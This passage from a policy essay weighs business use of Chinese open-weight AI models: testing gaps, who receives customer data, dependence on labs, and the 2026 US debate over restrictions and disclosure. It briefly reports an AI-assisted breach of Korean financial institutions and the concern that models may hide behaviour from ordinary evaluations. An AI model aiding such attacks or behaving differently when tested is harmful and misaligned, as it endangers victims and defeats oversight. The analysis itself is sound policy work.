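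Misuse is already happening. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The lab behind a closed model might have noticed the attack and banned the account. DeepSeek could have done the same if the attacker used its own service, but it is unclear whether that was the case.

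These evaluations are less informative about the traffic on Vercel's gateway. None of the 2026 tests covered V4 Flash, which processed more of the gateway's tokens in July than any other model. Testers chose the most capable models rather than the cheapest ones, which customers often used. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek and GLM models on its own servers without extra filters, and cautioned that results might differ on the labs' own services, especially for safeguards. Those services handled the open-weight traffic that Vercel counted in June and July.

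### Behaviour, data and dependence

Discussions of Chinese open-weight models often merge three concerns: how a model behaves, who receives the text customers send it, and how much customers come to rely on the lab. Changing who runs the model affects each concern differently.

| Concern | The lab runs the model | An American host runs it | The customer runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | as trained, plus any filters the lab adds | as trained, plus any filters the host adds | as trained, plus any changes the customer makes |
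| Data | text goes to the lab | text goes to the host | text stays with the customer |
| Dependence | the lab can change, reprice or withdraw the model | the customer can change hosts but needs the lab for new versions | the customer can keep its copy but needs the lab for new versions |

The open-weight requests counted in Vercel's June and July shares seem to have gone to the labs themselves, because Vercel counted only the four labs "that serve their own models on the gateway". Vercel doesn't state which country the servers were in. A Chinese lab that rented servers in Singapore or the United States would still receive the text of the requests.

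The August and September shares may have been calculated differently, so the same conclusion is less certain for those months. The June and July figures exclude requests to the same models on American hosts, and Vercel hasn't published how many there were.

A customer can tell the gateway which hosts to prefer, but that may not keep text away from a particular company, because the gateway can send it to another host if the first one fails. TechRepublic advises companies to record where each model runs, along with its version and licence.

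Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but avoids sending its data to Alibaba. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only on approved American providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This addresses the data concern but doesn't change how the model was trained to behave. An American model with weak safeguards could be just as easy to misuse as a Chinese one.

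Dependence on the models' developers is harder to avoid. The House committees noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. Neither the licences nor the restrictions would disable copies that companies already had, but most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July went to models added in the previous six months. Customers who replace models that quickly would soon want newer versions, so the old weights would protect them only temporarily.

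### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders test a model without the lab's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own machines. It measured the capabilities of closed American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires direct access to the weights.

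The House committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Even researchers who can run a model as often as they like may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Closed models have the same problem, and fewer people can examine them.

Privacy and monitoring can conflict. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this is a real drawback with customers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building, but the lab that made the model can't notice misuse. That may be a good trade for the hospital, since it can monitor its own staff. The danger comes mainly from other people who download the same model.

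The Fable 5 suspension is also a good argument for holding a copy of the weights. An order to Anthropic stopped every customer's access at once, including those with no connection to the government's concern. A company running its own model could have kept using it. Customers who use an open-weight model through its lab's service get this protection only if they can move quickly to another host.

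Competition is another benefit. Tech Policy Press argues that open-weight models help businesses adapt AI to specialised uses. It calls a ban a terrible idea but says the models' developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Low prices help defenders check more software, but attackers benefit from them too. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

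*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, which seems right. Openness has large benefits for most models, but labs can't recall released weights, which matters most for the few models that could do serious harm. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models.

### The US debate over restrictions

As of late November 2026, the United States had no general ban on businesses using Chinese open-weight models, although officials had considered restrictions several times. One plan would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules in summer 2025. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both efforts.

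Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the debate. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot AI of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of an American one. If true, the accusation would not by itself mean that the model is unsafe to use.

Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese labs, The Decoder wrote, citing the New York Times. Technology companies objected in an open letter, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that most of the companies backing the letter had business interests in open models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the opposition.

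The administration backed off for the time being, leaving open models out of its voluntary AI framework in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". The six included all four labs in Vercel's open-weight count.

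Congress concentrated on government use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them. That section would probably cover the model that Harvey, a legal-software company, made by further training Kimi K3. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported in September on another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

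On 15 November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule aimed at remote access to advanced American chips (BIS, 2026). The rule could make it harder for Chinese labs to train new models, but it doesn't restrict customers' use of existing ones.

Three days later, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. On 20 November, the House committees published recommendations under headings that included building an American alternative and "Know What Is Running".

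Some proposals would conflict with each other. Banning American companies from hosting Chinese models would end the arrangement that Airbnb uses to keep its data away from the Chinese labs. Customers who still wanted the models would have to run them privately or send their text to those labs. A trade blacklist might do little, since Z.ai's models gained customers on Vercel's gateway while the company was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

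Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring all models, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before they get market access. Regulators could enforce this through hosts and gateways, which handle most large-scale business use. The requirement would address dangerous behaviour whatever a model's origin, though it couldn't stop someone from downloading a model that had failed.

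Disclosure would be easier to introduce but would address less. A company that uses a gateway already has a record of which models handled its requests, but a company that buys software may not know that it contains a Chinese model, especially if the supplier has modified and renamed the model.
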